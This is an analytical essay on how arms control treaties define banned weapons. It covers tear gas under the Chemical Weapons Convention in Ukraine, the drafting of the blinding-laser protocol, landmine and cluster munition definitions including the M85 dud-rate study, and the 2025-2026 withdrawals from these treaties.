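Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 in which Russian forces used munitions filled with riot control agents or other toxic chemicals, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. The Kyiv Independent reported that the OPCW at first considered the information from both sides "insufficiently substantiated". Ukraine then asked the OPCW for technical help with particular incidents.

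In the first of these, on 20 September 2024, border guards near the village of Illinka heard a drone and then something hitting the bottom of their trench. A soldier went to look and found a metal grenade with Cyrillic markings and a pungent smell. His eyes watered for about five minutes, and his nose was blocked for about twenty. The OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories, working separately, found CS in the grenade and in the soil beside it. In its second report, the OPCW (2025) found CS in more grenades, from Ukrainian dugouts and a resting position. The third, the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), concerned a drone that came down near Mariivka in February 2025 after a guard shot at it. The two grenades found with the wreckage contained CS or related compounds.

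None of these reports identified who had used the gas. Ukraine had asked the OPCW to evaluate samples and evidence, and the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes OPCW staff as saying their mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from".

In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation of the Illinka attack, the first to link the use of CS to the Russian military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that shows a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. The OPCW's staff judged that Ukraine had handled the evidence to their standards, but they did not themselves determine who was responsible. On 19 November Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian regimental commander, Colonel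 Petr Popov, as a suspect, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026). They allege that troops acting on his orders dropped at least seven chemical grenades in the area. Six days later, 34 countries and the European Union called for an end to the use of riot control agents as a method of warfare in Ukraine.

Russia's envoy to the OPCW replied that the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026). Russia disputed the evidence, but did not defend dropping CS into a trench as law enforcement or argue for a narrower definition of "method of warfare". If Ukraine's account is right, the attacks are clear violations that Russia denies, and clearer wording would not have prevented them.

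The Illinka soldier's symptoms were no worse than those of many people police disperse with tear gas. In a trench, though, the gas can get soldiers killed without poisoning them. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russian drones drop these munitions to force soldiers out of their shelters, and Reuters has reported Western intelligence findings that Russian forces then fire on them in the open. A definition based only on the chemical's direct effects would not cover this danger, which explains why the Convention's ban depends on the setting in which the agent is used.

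A ban that applies only in some settings is harder to enforce than a ban on possession. Inspectors who find a stock of nerve agent munitions have found a violation, but Russia may lawfully make and store CS grenades for its police. Proving a breach therefore takes evidence of where a particular grenade fell and who dropped it. Ukrainian investigators needed more than two years to publish that evidence for the grenade at Illinka.

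## Blinding laser weapons: a ban narrowed while it was being drafted

Governments argued over the tear-gas exemption mostly after they had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Much of the argument over blinding lasers took place before governments joined the ban, and they wrote the results into its definition. The ban, the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), is usually called Protocol IV because it is the fourth protocol to a 1980 convention on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately.

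Armies already used lasers to measure the distance to a target and to mark it for guided weapons. These lasers can also blind people. The eye focuses the beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, making the light about 100,000 times more intense, and no treatment repairs the burn this causes. Binoculars increase the danger because they gather more light. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) concluded that no technical measure could yet distinguish laser weapons from range-finders, since their wavelengths and power overlapped. The drafters therefore had to define the banned weapons by their purpose, use or design.

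### From "expected result" to "specifically designed"

Sweden had campaigned for a ban for years. In 1986 it and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use laser weapons against people. Louise Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few governments with an interest in the weapons objected, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction.

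In August 1994, government experts were preparing a conference to review the 1980 convention, mainly because of landmines. Sweden proposed that the convention ban the use of laser beams against people "with the intention or expected result of seriously damaging the eyesight of persons". This wording covered any laser, whatever it was designed for. A soldier who deliberately aimed a range-finder at an enemy's eyes would have broken the rule. A commander who had one aimed at a tank, knowing that it would probably injure the crew, might also have broken it. The rule would not have covered unforeseen accidents or minor injuries.

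The Red Cross offered a shorter text, "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", with a second sentence protecting eyesight from laser weapons. The text mentioned neither intention nor foresight, and its first sentence applied to any means of blinding. Twelve of the thirteen countries that spoke favoured a ban on using lasers to blind, but many wanted wording that would protect range-finders and target markers. At an informal meeting the following January, several also refused to ban blinding without naming the type of weapon, and from then on the drafts covered only lasers.

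That month the chairman of the expert group proposed a compromise. Its first article banned the use of permanently blinding beams against people's eyesight as a method of warfare. The second banned laser weapons "primarily designed" to blind, a phrase that also entered the law on landmines the following year. The third exempted blinding that happened as a side effect of legitimate laser use. The first article still covered a soldier who misused a range-finder to blind people permanently, but it did not cover temporary blinding unless delegates chose a bracketed alternative, "serious damage". The second no longer covered weapons that had blinding as a secondary purpose.

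France wanted to remain free to use lasers to detect optical instruments. France and Britain also feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would be accused of doing it on purpose. Only the United States opposed having a protocol at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits", as Arkin reported in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (1995).

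American policy changed that summer, after Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. On 1 September 1995 Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations on a ban. This wording left out much more than the January draft. It did not cover the misuse of a laser built for another purpose, or the blinding of anyone looking through a gunsight or binoculars. Human Rights Watch thought the Pentagon had worded the statement to protect all its existing programmes. The group pointed out that in the 1980s an earlier defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had condemned possible Soviet blinding weapons without distinguishing between enhanced and unenhanced vision.

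When the review conference opened in Vienna three weeks later, the American phrase became the basis of Article 1, but delegates disagreed about what it meant. The American delegation said "specifically" covered a weapon even if blinding was only one of its functions. The French understood it as "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". Doswald-Beck, for the Red Cross, urged the delegates to write the American meaning into the text, and they did. On this point the final ban is wider than the January draft. Austria also won a ban on transferring the weapons, which no earlier draft had contained.

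Delegates dropped the general rule against using lasers to blind. Britain and the United States argued that the rule would expose soldiers to war crimes charges, and Britain said it would have to restrict its normal use of lasers, which would make other weapons less accurate. Germany replied that delegates should worry about potential victims of blinding rather than potential war criminals. The United States also rejected the phrase "method of warfare", which had already caused it difficulty in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

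Germany then proposed to forbid commanders from *ordering* the use of lasers to blind people. China objected that this would not cover a soldier who blinded people on his own initiative. Bulgaria proposed to forbid the use of any laser device "as a laser weapon". On the evening of 3 October, a few delegations met informally and settled on a duty to take precautions instead of a prohibition. They also added an exception for lasers used against optical equipment, apparently so that certain delegations could accept the duty. They presented the package to the other delegations as the only possible compromise. Most delegations had wanted a general rule. Fifteen states commented on the result, and many regretted that it was not stricter.

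### The adopted text, article by article

Article 1 prohibits the use of any laser weapon "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of its combat functions. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the ban by giving a blinding weapon a second function. But the test depends on design, so a laser that can blind is not banned if it was designed only for other purposes. An army that bought industrial lasers to blind people could argue that nobody had designed them as blinding weapons. That argument would not work for industrial chlorine bought for use as a weapon, because under the Chemical Weapons Convention the test is what the holder of a chemical intends to do with it.

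The article protects only "unenhanced vision", which it defines as the naked eye or the eye with corrective devices. The American delegation said that corrective devices meant glasses and contact lenses. A sniper using a telescopic sight and an artillery observer using binoculars therefore fall outside the definition, although they are among the people an enemy would most want to blind.

The Protocol bans the use and transfer of blinding laser weapons. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, and the chairman shared their doubts. The Protocol does not mention production, development or stockpiling. A government may therefore design, build and store blinding weapons, although it may not use them in war or transfer them to anyone.

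Article 2 requires governments using any laser system to take "all feasible precautions" against permanently blinding people, including training their forces. Some delegates said informally that these precautions could also include eye-safe range-finders. Doswald-Beck reads the article as clearly ruling out orders to blind enemy soldiers with lasers built for other purposes. That reading is reasonable, since a commander who gives such an order is not taking precautions against blinding. Still, the article replaced a flat rule with a standard, and people can disagree about what is feasible in battle. The article also protects only unenhanced vision.

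Under Article 3, the prohibition does not cover blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck considers an injury incidental if a laser disables a camera and the beam happens to hit someone nearby. But if a soldier fires the laser at binoculars, the beam passes through the lenses without damaging them and blinds the person holding them. She argues that this injury is direct and deliberate, so Article 3 does not excuse it. Arkin disagrees, arguing that the letter of the law prohibits only lasers used against the naked eye. Even if Doswald-Beck is right about Article 3, a weapon designed to blind only people who use binoculars falls outside the ban because it does not meet the definition in Article 1.

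Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling. It equates serious disability with visual acuity below 20/200, measured using both eyes. Someone at that limit sees at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can see at 200 feet. The United States had proposed 20/400, which would have required a worse injury.

John Marshall, an eye specialist whom the Red Cross brought to Vienna, advised against any such acuity figure. Acuity measures how blurred a person's sight is, and health officials had adopted it largely because of their work on cataracts. A laser destroys patches of the retina, which removes part of the visual field, and acuity does not measure that loss. Marshall and a United Nations specialist suggested describing the disability instead. A few delegations insisted on a number to help establish whether the Protocol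 had been violated, and one added that its weapons designers needed it too. The second reason is worrying because a designer who knows the limit can design a weapon to stay just inside it.

An injury from the 1991 Gulf War shows what these definitions can leave out. An American soldier was looking at an Iraqi bunker through a range-finder with his left eye when he saw a red flash and lost the sight of that eye. The range-finder magnified his view, so his vision was arguably not "unenhanced". If his right eye was healthy, he also would not count as blind on a test that measures both eyes together.

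### Two weapons of 1995

While diplomats were preparing for Vienna, the Chinese state company Norinco exhibited a "Portable Laser Disturber", the ZM-87, at an arms fair in the Philippines. It weighed about 33 kilograms with its tripod. According to the sales leaflet, one of its major uses was "to injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers with laser pulses, especially anyone aiming through an optical instrument. It could also damage electronic sensors.

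Article 1 most clearly covers weapons like the ZM-87. The French reading of "specifically" would have exempted it because it had a second function against sensors, but the words "one of their combat functions" rule that out. The main evidence of what its designers intended is an unusually explicit leaflet. If the leaflet had described the same machine as a sensor jammer with a dazzling effect, the case would have been much harder to prove. Doswald-Beck wrote in 1996 that Norinco had apparently withdrawn the ZM-87 from the market.

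The American Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS) was a laser mounted on an M16 rifle, which the US Army said could burn a human retina from 3,000 feet. The Army said its purpose was to find and disable enemy optical devices. In a 1994 memorandum quoted by Human Rights Watch, Army lawyers called its effect on people "ancillary" and concluded that even a ban on weapons intended solely to blind would not affect it. On 31 August 1995, one day before Perry's announcement, the Army awarded a contract for the first fifty combat units of about 2,500 planned.

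The adopted text gave the United States two more good arguments for keeping the LCMS: it covered only the blinding of unenhanced vision, and it made an exception for lasers used against optical equipment. The Pentagon cancelled the LCMS anyway. On 5 October, the day negotiators in Vienna settled the text, it ordered the Army to stop the programme, and it announced the decision a week later. A spokesman said that Perry wanted to take the lead by "swearing off the development and use" of lasers intentionally designed to blind people. This went further than the Protocol, which allows development.

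### Dazzlers and the problem of distance

A dazzler is a laser meant to overwhelm a person's sight briefly without lasting damage. Britain fitted one, the Laser Dazzle Sight, to warships in the early 1980s to make attacking pilots turn away, and later withdrew it. Article 1 covers only weapons designed to blind permanently, so dazzlers are lawful if they are in fact meant to have only a temporary effect.

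With no change to its settings, the ZM-87 was a dazzler at one range and a blinding weapon at another, because a laser beam spreads as it travels and its light is more concentrated close to the source. By Norinco's figures, the ZM-87 could temporarily blind people at ten kilometres and injure their eyes at two to three. If its beam spread at a steady rate, it would cover one-sixteenth of the area at 2.5 kilometres that it covered at ten, and would be about sixteen times as intense. It could injure the eye of someone looking through a sight that magnified seven times from almost five kilometres away.

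Doswald-Beck thought that any laser weapon that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. She also noticed that technical articles in the early 1990s tended to mention only the dazzling effect on people. This would be relabelling if the weapons themselves had not changed. Permanent damage is more likely in daylight, because the beam has to be brighter to dazzle. Bengt Anderberg, a Swedish general, and the laser specialist Myron Wolbarsht thought it almost impossible to dazzle someone by day without causing permanent damage, and saw a great risk of damage even at night.

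Engineers have since partly solved this problem with devices that measure the distance to the person and adjust their power to suit. The US Air Force built a prototype called PHaSR that used an eye-safe range-finder to do this. In 2018 the manufacturer B.E. Meyers announced that the US Marine Corps would buy 1,653 of its Glare Recoil dazzlers, which reduce their output when they detect people or objects near the beam, according to *Laser blinding weapons*, a page on the safety website LaserPointerSafety.com.

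Automatic power control weakens the claim that any dazzler must also blind, but a level that is safe for the naked eye may not be safe for someone using binoculars, and the protection depends on the sensor working and nobody overriding it. The Protocol does not explicitly require such a control, though Article 2 might where fitting one is feasible. A dazzler without one would still pass the design test if its makers intended only a temporary effect. Sweden's "expected result" wording would have given a clearer answer, because anyone who fires such a device at a person a few metres away can expect to injure them.

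### Laser incidents at sea and in the air

Most of the recent accusations involve ships and aircraft of countries that are not at war with each other. TWZ's *German Surveillance Plane Targeted By Chinese Warship's Laser In Red Sea* (2025) lists several that involve China. In April 2018, according to the Pentagon, a military-grade laser slightly injured two pilots of an American transport aircraft in Djibouti, where China has a base. The US Navy accused a Chinese destroyer of aiming a laser at a patrol aircraft near Guam in February 2020, and Australia made a similar complaint two years later. Forces News reported that China denied the 2020 accusation and said the aircraft had circled low over its ship despite repeated warnings. In February 2023 the Philippine Coast Guard said a Chinese coast guard vessel had temporarily blinded crew members with a laser, according to Radio Free Asia's *Philippine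 Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023).

In July 2025 Germany summoned the Chinese ambassador after a warship aimed a laser at a German surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea and the aircraft's crew broke off their mission. The newspaper *Bild* called it a "blinding laser", but Naharnet's *Berlin says China targeted German plane with laser over Red Sea* reported that it was not immediately clear whether the device was a weapon or a guidance system. That November, the crew of the Russian ship *Yantar* pointed lasers at British pilots tracking the ship, which the Royal Navy (2025) called reckless.

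These incidents are poor tests of whether governments obey Protocol IV, because the 1980 convention it belongs to applies to armed conflict. Austria proposed that the Protocol also apply in peacetime, and seven states wanted it to apply in all circumstances, but the final text has no such clause. A crew that used even a purpose-built blinding weapon against a patrol aircraft in peacetime might therefore not violate Article 1. Other rules are more relevant, such as the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which naval forces use to avoid accidents and specifically addresses harmful lasers.

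Even in wartime, the victims would struggle to apply the design test, because neither a recording of the flash nor an eye doctor's examination of the injury shows what the laser's designers intended. In the 2020 case, the beam was invisible to the naked eye and only a sensor on the aircraft detected it, according to a US Navy account in the magazine Seapower. False reports add to the difficulty. In late November 2026, Facebook posts claimed that a Chinese naval laser had blinded a Filipino soldier aboard the grounded ship *Sierra Madre*. VERA Files' *NO report of Chinese ship hitting BRP Sierra Madre personnel with laser* (2026) found no verified report of it and noted that the posts carried an AI label.

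Lasers meant to destroy equipment are spreading. In September 2026 the US Navy's top officer issued a directive to get high-energy lasers to sailors as soon as possible, as Ceder reported in *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights* (2026). These weapons can damage eyes, but Article 1 covers them only if blinding people is one of the functions they were designed for.

### Whether the ban held

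Twenty years after the Vienna conference, Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presented the Protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons. It said that blinding lasers "have never been produced or used in armed conflict", even by states outside the Protocol, and suggested that stigma may have contributed to this.

The claim about production is too strong. Human Rights Watch had itself reported in 1995 that at least five American laser weapons existed as prototypes, and that Norinco was marketing the ZM-87 with a full specification sheet. More recently, TWZ published a photograph, credited to China Military Online, of a Chinese soldier aiming a device captioned as a WJG-2002 handheld laser weapon. The photograph is evidence that China makes portable laser weapons, but not that it designed this one to blind people permanently, since it could be a dazzler or a device for disabling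 sensors. If it is a blinding weapon, making it did not violate the Protocol.

The claim about use is also doubtful for the period before the ban. American military medical intelligence considered it highly probable that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war. A 1997 CIA document, quoted in *Laser blinding weapons*, reports over 4,000 documented Iranian eye casualties from Iraqi lasers and infers that Iraq used some of the lasers specifically to cause injuries. If this is right, the weapon had been used before the Protocol banned it, contrary to what the Protocol's supporters often say. At least some of the Iraqi lasers were probably tank range-finders, and the negotiators in Vienna removed the misuse of such devices against people from the prohibition.

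Since 1995 there has been no well-documented case of an army blinding enemy soldiers in war with a laser built for that purpose. The Protocol has no inspectors, and delegates dropped an Austrian draft article on consulting over compliance, so the lack of cases is weak evidence about what armies have stockpiled. It is better evidence against large-scale use, because doctors would notice hundreds of soldiers with burned retinas.

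Critics argued from the start that governments had banned what their armies did not want and allowed the rest. In November 1995, the European Parliament regretted that the Protocol allowed production and left loopholes for weapons aimed at optical systems. The exceptions do match the laser uses the American delegation said it needed, which were targeting, range-finding and countering optical devices. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding.

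This explains the text well, but it does not fully explain why the LCMS was cancelled. The Army had ordered the weapon only five weeks earlier, and the exceptions would have let the Army keep it. Doubts about its military usefulness probably made the decision easier, but so did the campaign against blinding, which had persuaded Perry to change a policy his own lawyers had defended. Doswald-Beck observed in 1996 that governments were following the Protocol's general aim and not relying on its exceptions, and she hoped that this would make further negotiation unnecessary. If governments had relied on the exceptions, the Army could still have bought its 2,500 rifle-mounted lasers without anyone reinterpreting the treaty.

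## Landmines and cluster munitions: tight definitions and open withdrawal

Negotiators dropped the phrase "primarily designed" from the ban on blinding lasers in October 1995. Seven months later, governments put it into new rules on landmines under the same 1980 convention. They had failed to agree on a total ban, and *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a short history by the UN's disarmament office, traces the Ottawa Convention of 1997 to that failure. A coalition of mostly small and middle-sized states wrote the Ottawa Convention outside the UN's usual procedure, which requires consensus. Many of the same states used this method again in 2008 for the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

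Both treaties tightly define the weapons they cover and forbid members to use, make or store them. Since 2025, five European states have left the Ottawa Convention, and one of them, Lithuania, has also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

### One word in the definition of a mine

*Amended Protocol II* (1996) defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person touches it or comes near. Suppose an air force scatters mines over a bombed runway to delay repairs. The maker can say that the mines are mainly meant for bulldozers, although they also explode when a worker walks up to them. By that description, they are not anti-personnel mines, and the protocol's stricter rules for such mines do not apply. The protocol does not specify how to rank a mine's functions, so the maker's description could determine which rules apply.

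Governments had a narrower reason for including the word "primarily". Armies often fit vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when someone tries to lift or disarm it. Because a person triggers the device, a strict definition might classify every vehicle mine fitted with one as an anti-personnel mine. In a 1998 declaration, reproduced in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, Austria said it understood "primarily" to clarify that these vehicle mines were not covered. If that was the aim, the word exempted far more than necessary.

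National Academies Press' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II* reprints the two texts together. The Convention drops "primarily" from the protocol's definition of an anti-personnel mine, so the runway mine is banned whatever its maker calls its main purpose. Under a separate sentence, a mine designed for a vehicle "as opposed to a person" does not become an anti-personnel mine merely because it has an anti-handling device. This exemption is limited to devices that react when someone tampers with a mine or intentionally disturbs it, so it does not cover a device that goes off when a farmer stumbles on the mine.

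The word "designed" in the convention's definition still causes disagreement. Some vehicle mines have fuses so sensitive that a person walking past can set them off. Some governments and campaigners think the convention bans any mine that a person can detonate, while others think it bans only mines designed to be detonated by a person. A definition based on whether a person can detonate the mine, regardless of its designers' intent, would have settled this.

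The rest of the convention leaves less room for argument. It applies "under any circumstances", allows no reservations, and gives members four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines.

### Five conditions for an exemption

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. In February 2007, governments meeting in Oslo set out to ban those that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians". That phrase alone would have let each government decide that its own weapons were acceptable, so the drafters identified two kinds of harm and based the definition on them. The bomblets hit everyone in a wide area during an attack, and those that fail to explode,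 known as duds, kill people afterwards.

The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* begins by covering every conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It then leaves out a few kinds, such as those that release smoke or flares. The most important exclusion is for a munition that has all of the following features, "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions":

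- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs down and leaves the fuse dead.

The single-target condition addresses the area effect, because a submunition that detects a single vehicle does not have to cover a whole field. The limit of nine submunitions reduces both the area effect and the number of duds. The minimum weight rules out the small bomblets that a child can easily pick up. The two electronic features reduce the danger from duds, and the second is a backup for the first.

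One permitted weapon is the German SMArt 155, an artillery shell with two submunitions that descend by parachute and scan the ground for armoured vehicles. The American CBU-105 bomb also uses sensors to find vehicles, but it is banned because it releases forty submunitions.

The exclusion requires all five of these features, so a redesign that qualifies has to remove most of the harm. If any one feature had been enough, a manufacturer could have added a cheap self-destruct fuse to an old bomblet and kept selling it. The 400-gram limit of 1868 did not force redesigns to be less harmful, because adding weight to an explosive bullet does not reduce the harm to the person it hits.

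The treaty's numerical limits still leave some room for redesign. A weapon that releases 21-kilogram submunitions falls outside the definition, although few of them would fit in a shell. National laws may also omit part of the treaty's reasoning. Canada's implementing act repeats the five conditions but leaves out the words about avoiding area effects and duds, so a Canadian court would have less basis for ruling against a new weapon that met every condition but still scattered dangerous duds.

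### The M85 in Lebanon

Before the final negotiations in Dublin in May 2008, several governments, including Britain's, wanted a simpler exemption. Some wanted to exempt any bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism, and others also wanted to set a maximum failure rate, such as 1 per cent. Their best example was the M85, an Israeli bomblet that weighs 292 grams and was widely considered the most reliable of its kind. Manufacturers and armies said that fewer than 1 per cent of M85s failed. British commanders, whose forces fired more than 100,000 in Iraq in 2003, assumed a failure rate of 0.74 per cent.

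In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared such claims with what Israel's M85s had left behind in southern Lebanon in 2006. King was a former British bomb-disposal officer, Dullum a Norwegian defence scientist and Østern an adviser at the charity Norwegian People's Aid. Israel had not disclosed how many shells it fired or where, so they worked out the failure rate from what remained on the ground.

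Each shell held 49 bomblets and left behind an empty casing and a part from its base. The researchers could estimate how many shells had opened over a site by finding these remains and tracing the pattern of impacts. Clearance teams then searched for duds on and below the surface. The researchers confirmed 19 M85 sites and studied six in detail, and three of those six had clear enough evidence for a firm figure.

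| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | at most 4 | 196 | 19 | at least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The sample is small, and it is biased because clearance organisations knew of a site only if it contained duds. At a true failure rate of 1 per cent, about six shells in ten would leave no dud, so the researchers would not have heard of them. But this bias cannot explain the results. If bomblets failed independently at that rate, a shell would leave six or more duds only about once in 100,000 firings. The researchers also excluded shells that opened too low or not at all. Including them would have raised the failure rate at CBU 601 Alpha to 25 per cent.

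The bomblet's design explains part of the gap. As an M85 falls, a ribbon unscrews its striker, and the spin it keeps from the shell moves a slide into the armed position. Arming also lights a self-destruct fuse, which should set off the detonator after 15 seconds if the impact does not. The self-destruct mechanism therefore works only if the bomblet has armed, and it relies on the same detonator as the impact fuse. In Lebanon, about half the duds from shells that opened normally had armed fully, so both mechanisms had failed in them.

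Tests had hidden this weakness. In 2006 Norway fired 9,408 M85s onto flat, hard gravel and counted 104 duds, a rate of 1.11 per cent. The hard surface set off nearly all the bomblets on impact, so the self-destruct mechanism came into play in only 35 cases, and it failed in nine of them. Stronger propellant charges also produced more duds because they made the shells spin faster, and some armies' guns could fire stronger charges than any Norway used.

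King and colleagues concluded that nobody could verify compliance with a failure-rate limit, because a government could choose the ground, charge and averaging method for its tests, and most kept their test data secret. Britain had reported a failure rate of 1.9 per cent by combining 2.3 per cent from one trial with 0.74 per cent from factory tests.

Some supporters of the M85 cited a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent, treating unarmed duds as safe. *Dangerous dud rate*, by Norwegian People's Aid, reports that when testers put unarmed duds into concrete mixers to imitate rough handling, 19.4 per cent of the M85s exploded.

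Even a true failure rate of 1 per cent would have left about 40,000 duds in Lebanon, because Israel fired roughly four million bomblets of all types there. Britain agreed to give up its M85s during the Dublin conference. The final treaty has five conditions in place of a failure rate, and the M85 meets none of them. The evidence from Lebanon removed the main technical argument for the exemption, but campaigners were also pressing for a ban, so it is hard to say how much the evidence contributed to these outcomes.

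### The proposal to exempt weapons made after 1980

The governments with the largest stocks, including the United States, Russia and China, stayed outside the cluster convention. In November 2011 the members of the older 1980 convention considered a rival text that those governments could accept. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed newer ones that had either a single safeguard, such as self-destruction, or a failure rate of no more than 1 per cent. For up to twelve years, governments could also have kept using newer weapons that met neither condition.

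A weapon's year of manufacture is easy to check but a poor guide to how much harm it does. All the M85s that King and colleagues saw in Lebanon dated from 1990 and had a self-destruct mechanism, so the draft would have allowed them. Many of the weapons it would have banned were already near the end of their service lives.

Supporters replied that a modest rule for the countries that owned most of the weapons would protect more civilians than a strict rule for countries that owned few. This was a serious argument, because the draft would have required the United States alone to give up a large part of its stock. But about fifty states objected that the draft would legally approve weapons many of them had just banned. The convention's members decide by consensus, so the proposal failed.

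### Joint operations with states outside the treaty

The treaty's tight definition of cluster munitions did not settle what members could do alongside allies who still used them. In the text that the UK Government publishes, Article 1 forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. But Article 21 lets their forces join military operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions. Members must also discourage such use, and may not expressly request it when they alone control the choice of weapon.

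Suppose a Canadian officer in a joint headquarters directs an attack by American aircraft that may carry cluster bombs. Campaigners such as Human Rights Watch say Article 21 allows him to take part in the operation but not to knowingly help use the bombs. Canada, Britain and Australia have read the article as an exception to the ban on assistance. Canada's statute lets its officers direct or authorise activities that may involve an ally's use of cluster munitions.

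The governments can point to the paragraph of Article 21 that allows joint operations, which begins "Notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1". The campaigners' reading fits better with the duty to discourage use, since an officer can hardly discourage an attack he is directing. The dispute is about an actor who is not bound by the ban, so improving the five conditions would not resolve it.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

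Lithuania's parliament voted on 18 July 2024 to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, by 103 votes to one with three abstentions (Perminas, *Lithuania leaves convention banning cluster munitions*, 2024). No state had left a humanitarian disarmament treaty before. The defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would refuse to use (Lex International, *Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, 2024).

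Lithuania gave notice on 6 September 2024 that it would leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The government said in its notice, which the United Nations published as *Lithuania* (2024), that it had never held cluster munitions and had joined in the hope that every state in the region would follow. Russia had not joined and was using the weapons widely in Ukraine. The government also claimed that technical advances, including "enhanced safety mechanisms and self-destruct features", had reduced the danger to civilians.

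Norwegian People's Aid responded by reissuing the M85 study. In its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), the charity accepted that new self-destruct mechanisms had appeared since 2008, notably in Russia, but said that no new weapon meaningfully changed the study's conclusions. The charity campaigns against cluster munitions, so it is not neutral. Still, Lithuania named no weapon and gave no failure rate in its notice.

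On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). The mine-clearance charity MAG says the treaty stopped binding the Baltic states on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

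All five withdrawing states linked their decision to Russia. Estonia's notice, which the United Nations published as *Estonia* (2025), cited the "deteriorated security situation". Russia never joined the convention, and its dense minefields in southern Ukraine helped to stop a Ukrainian offensive in 2023, which showed how useful mines could be to a defender.

The convention's rule against leaving during a war also gave Russia's neighbours a reason to leave before one started. A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but if the departing state is in an armed conflict when that period ends, it remains bound until the conflict ends. In *Legality and Reality*, a paper for an Estonian defence institute, Delval and Rogers (2026) argue that the five left while they still lawfully could.

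Ukraine was already at war and could not leave in this way, so it told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention from 17 July. The one-sentence notice, *Ukraine* (2025), relies on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties without naming an article. The foreign ministry had said in June that nobody could have foreseen the present circumstances when Ukraine joined.

Delval and Rogers read this as an appeal to the rule that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from a treaty. They find the argument hard to sustain because the convention exists to restrain the use of mines in armed conflict. Ukraine did not foresee an invasion on this scale, but the ban was written for wars in which mines are useful.

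The other members rejected Ukraine's suspension of the convention at their meeting in December 2025. Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mines* records that they affirmed the convention does not allow it. They also addressed Ukraine as a state that was still a party.

### Whether open exit is better than quiet erosion

Lithuania's departure from the cluster munitions convention is the best evidence that when a definition is hard to reinterpret, governments under pressure to weaken a ban withdraw openly instead. Lithuania made the same argument about self-destruct mechanisms that Britain and others had made for an exemption before 2008. If that exemption had survived, Lithuania could have bought bomblets like the M85 and remained a member. The adopted text banned them on five separate grounds, so a government that wanted them had to leave the treaty or break it.

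The landmine withdrawals support the idea less well. The five governments wanted mines that would slow and injure advancing soldiers. An ordinary mine that explodes under a soldier's foot is "primarily designed" to do that, so any plausible definition would cover it, and restoring the word "primarily" would not have helped them. They might well have left a loosely worded ban too. The Ottawa definition had also been in force for 26 years before any state withdrew, and Russia's war changed the governments' minds.

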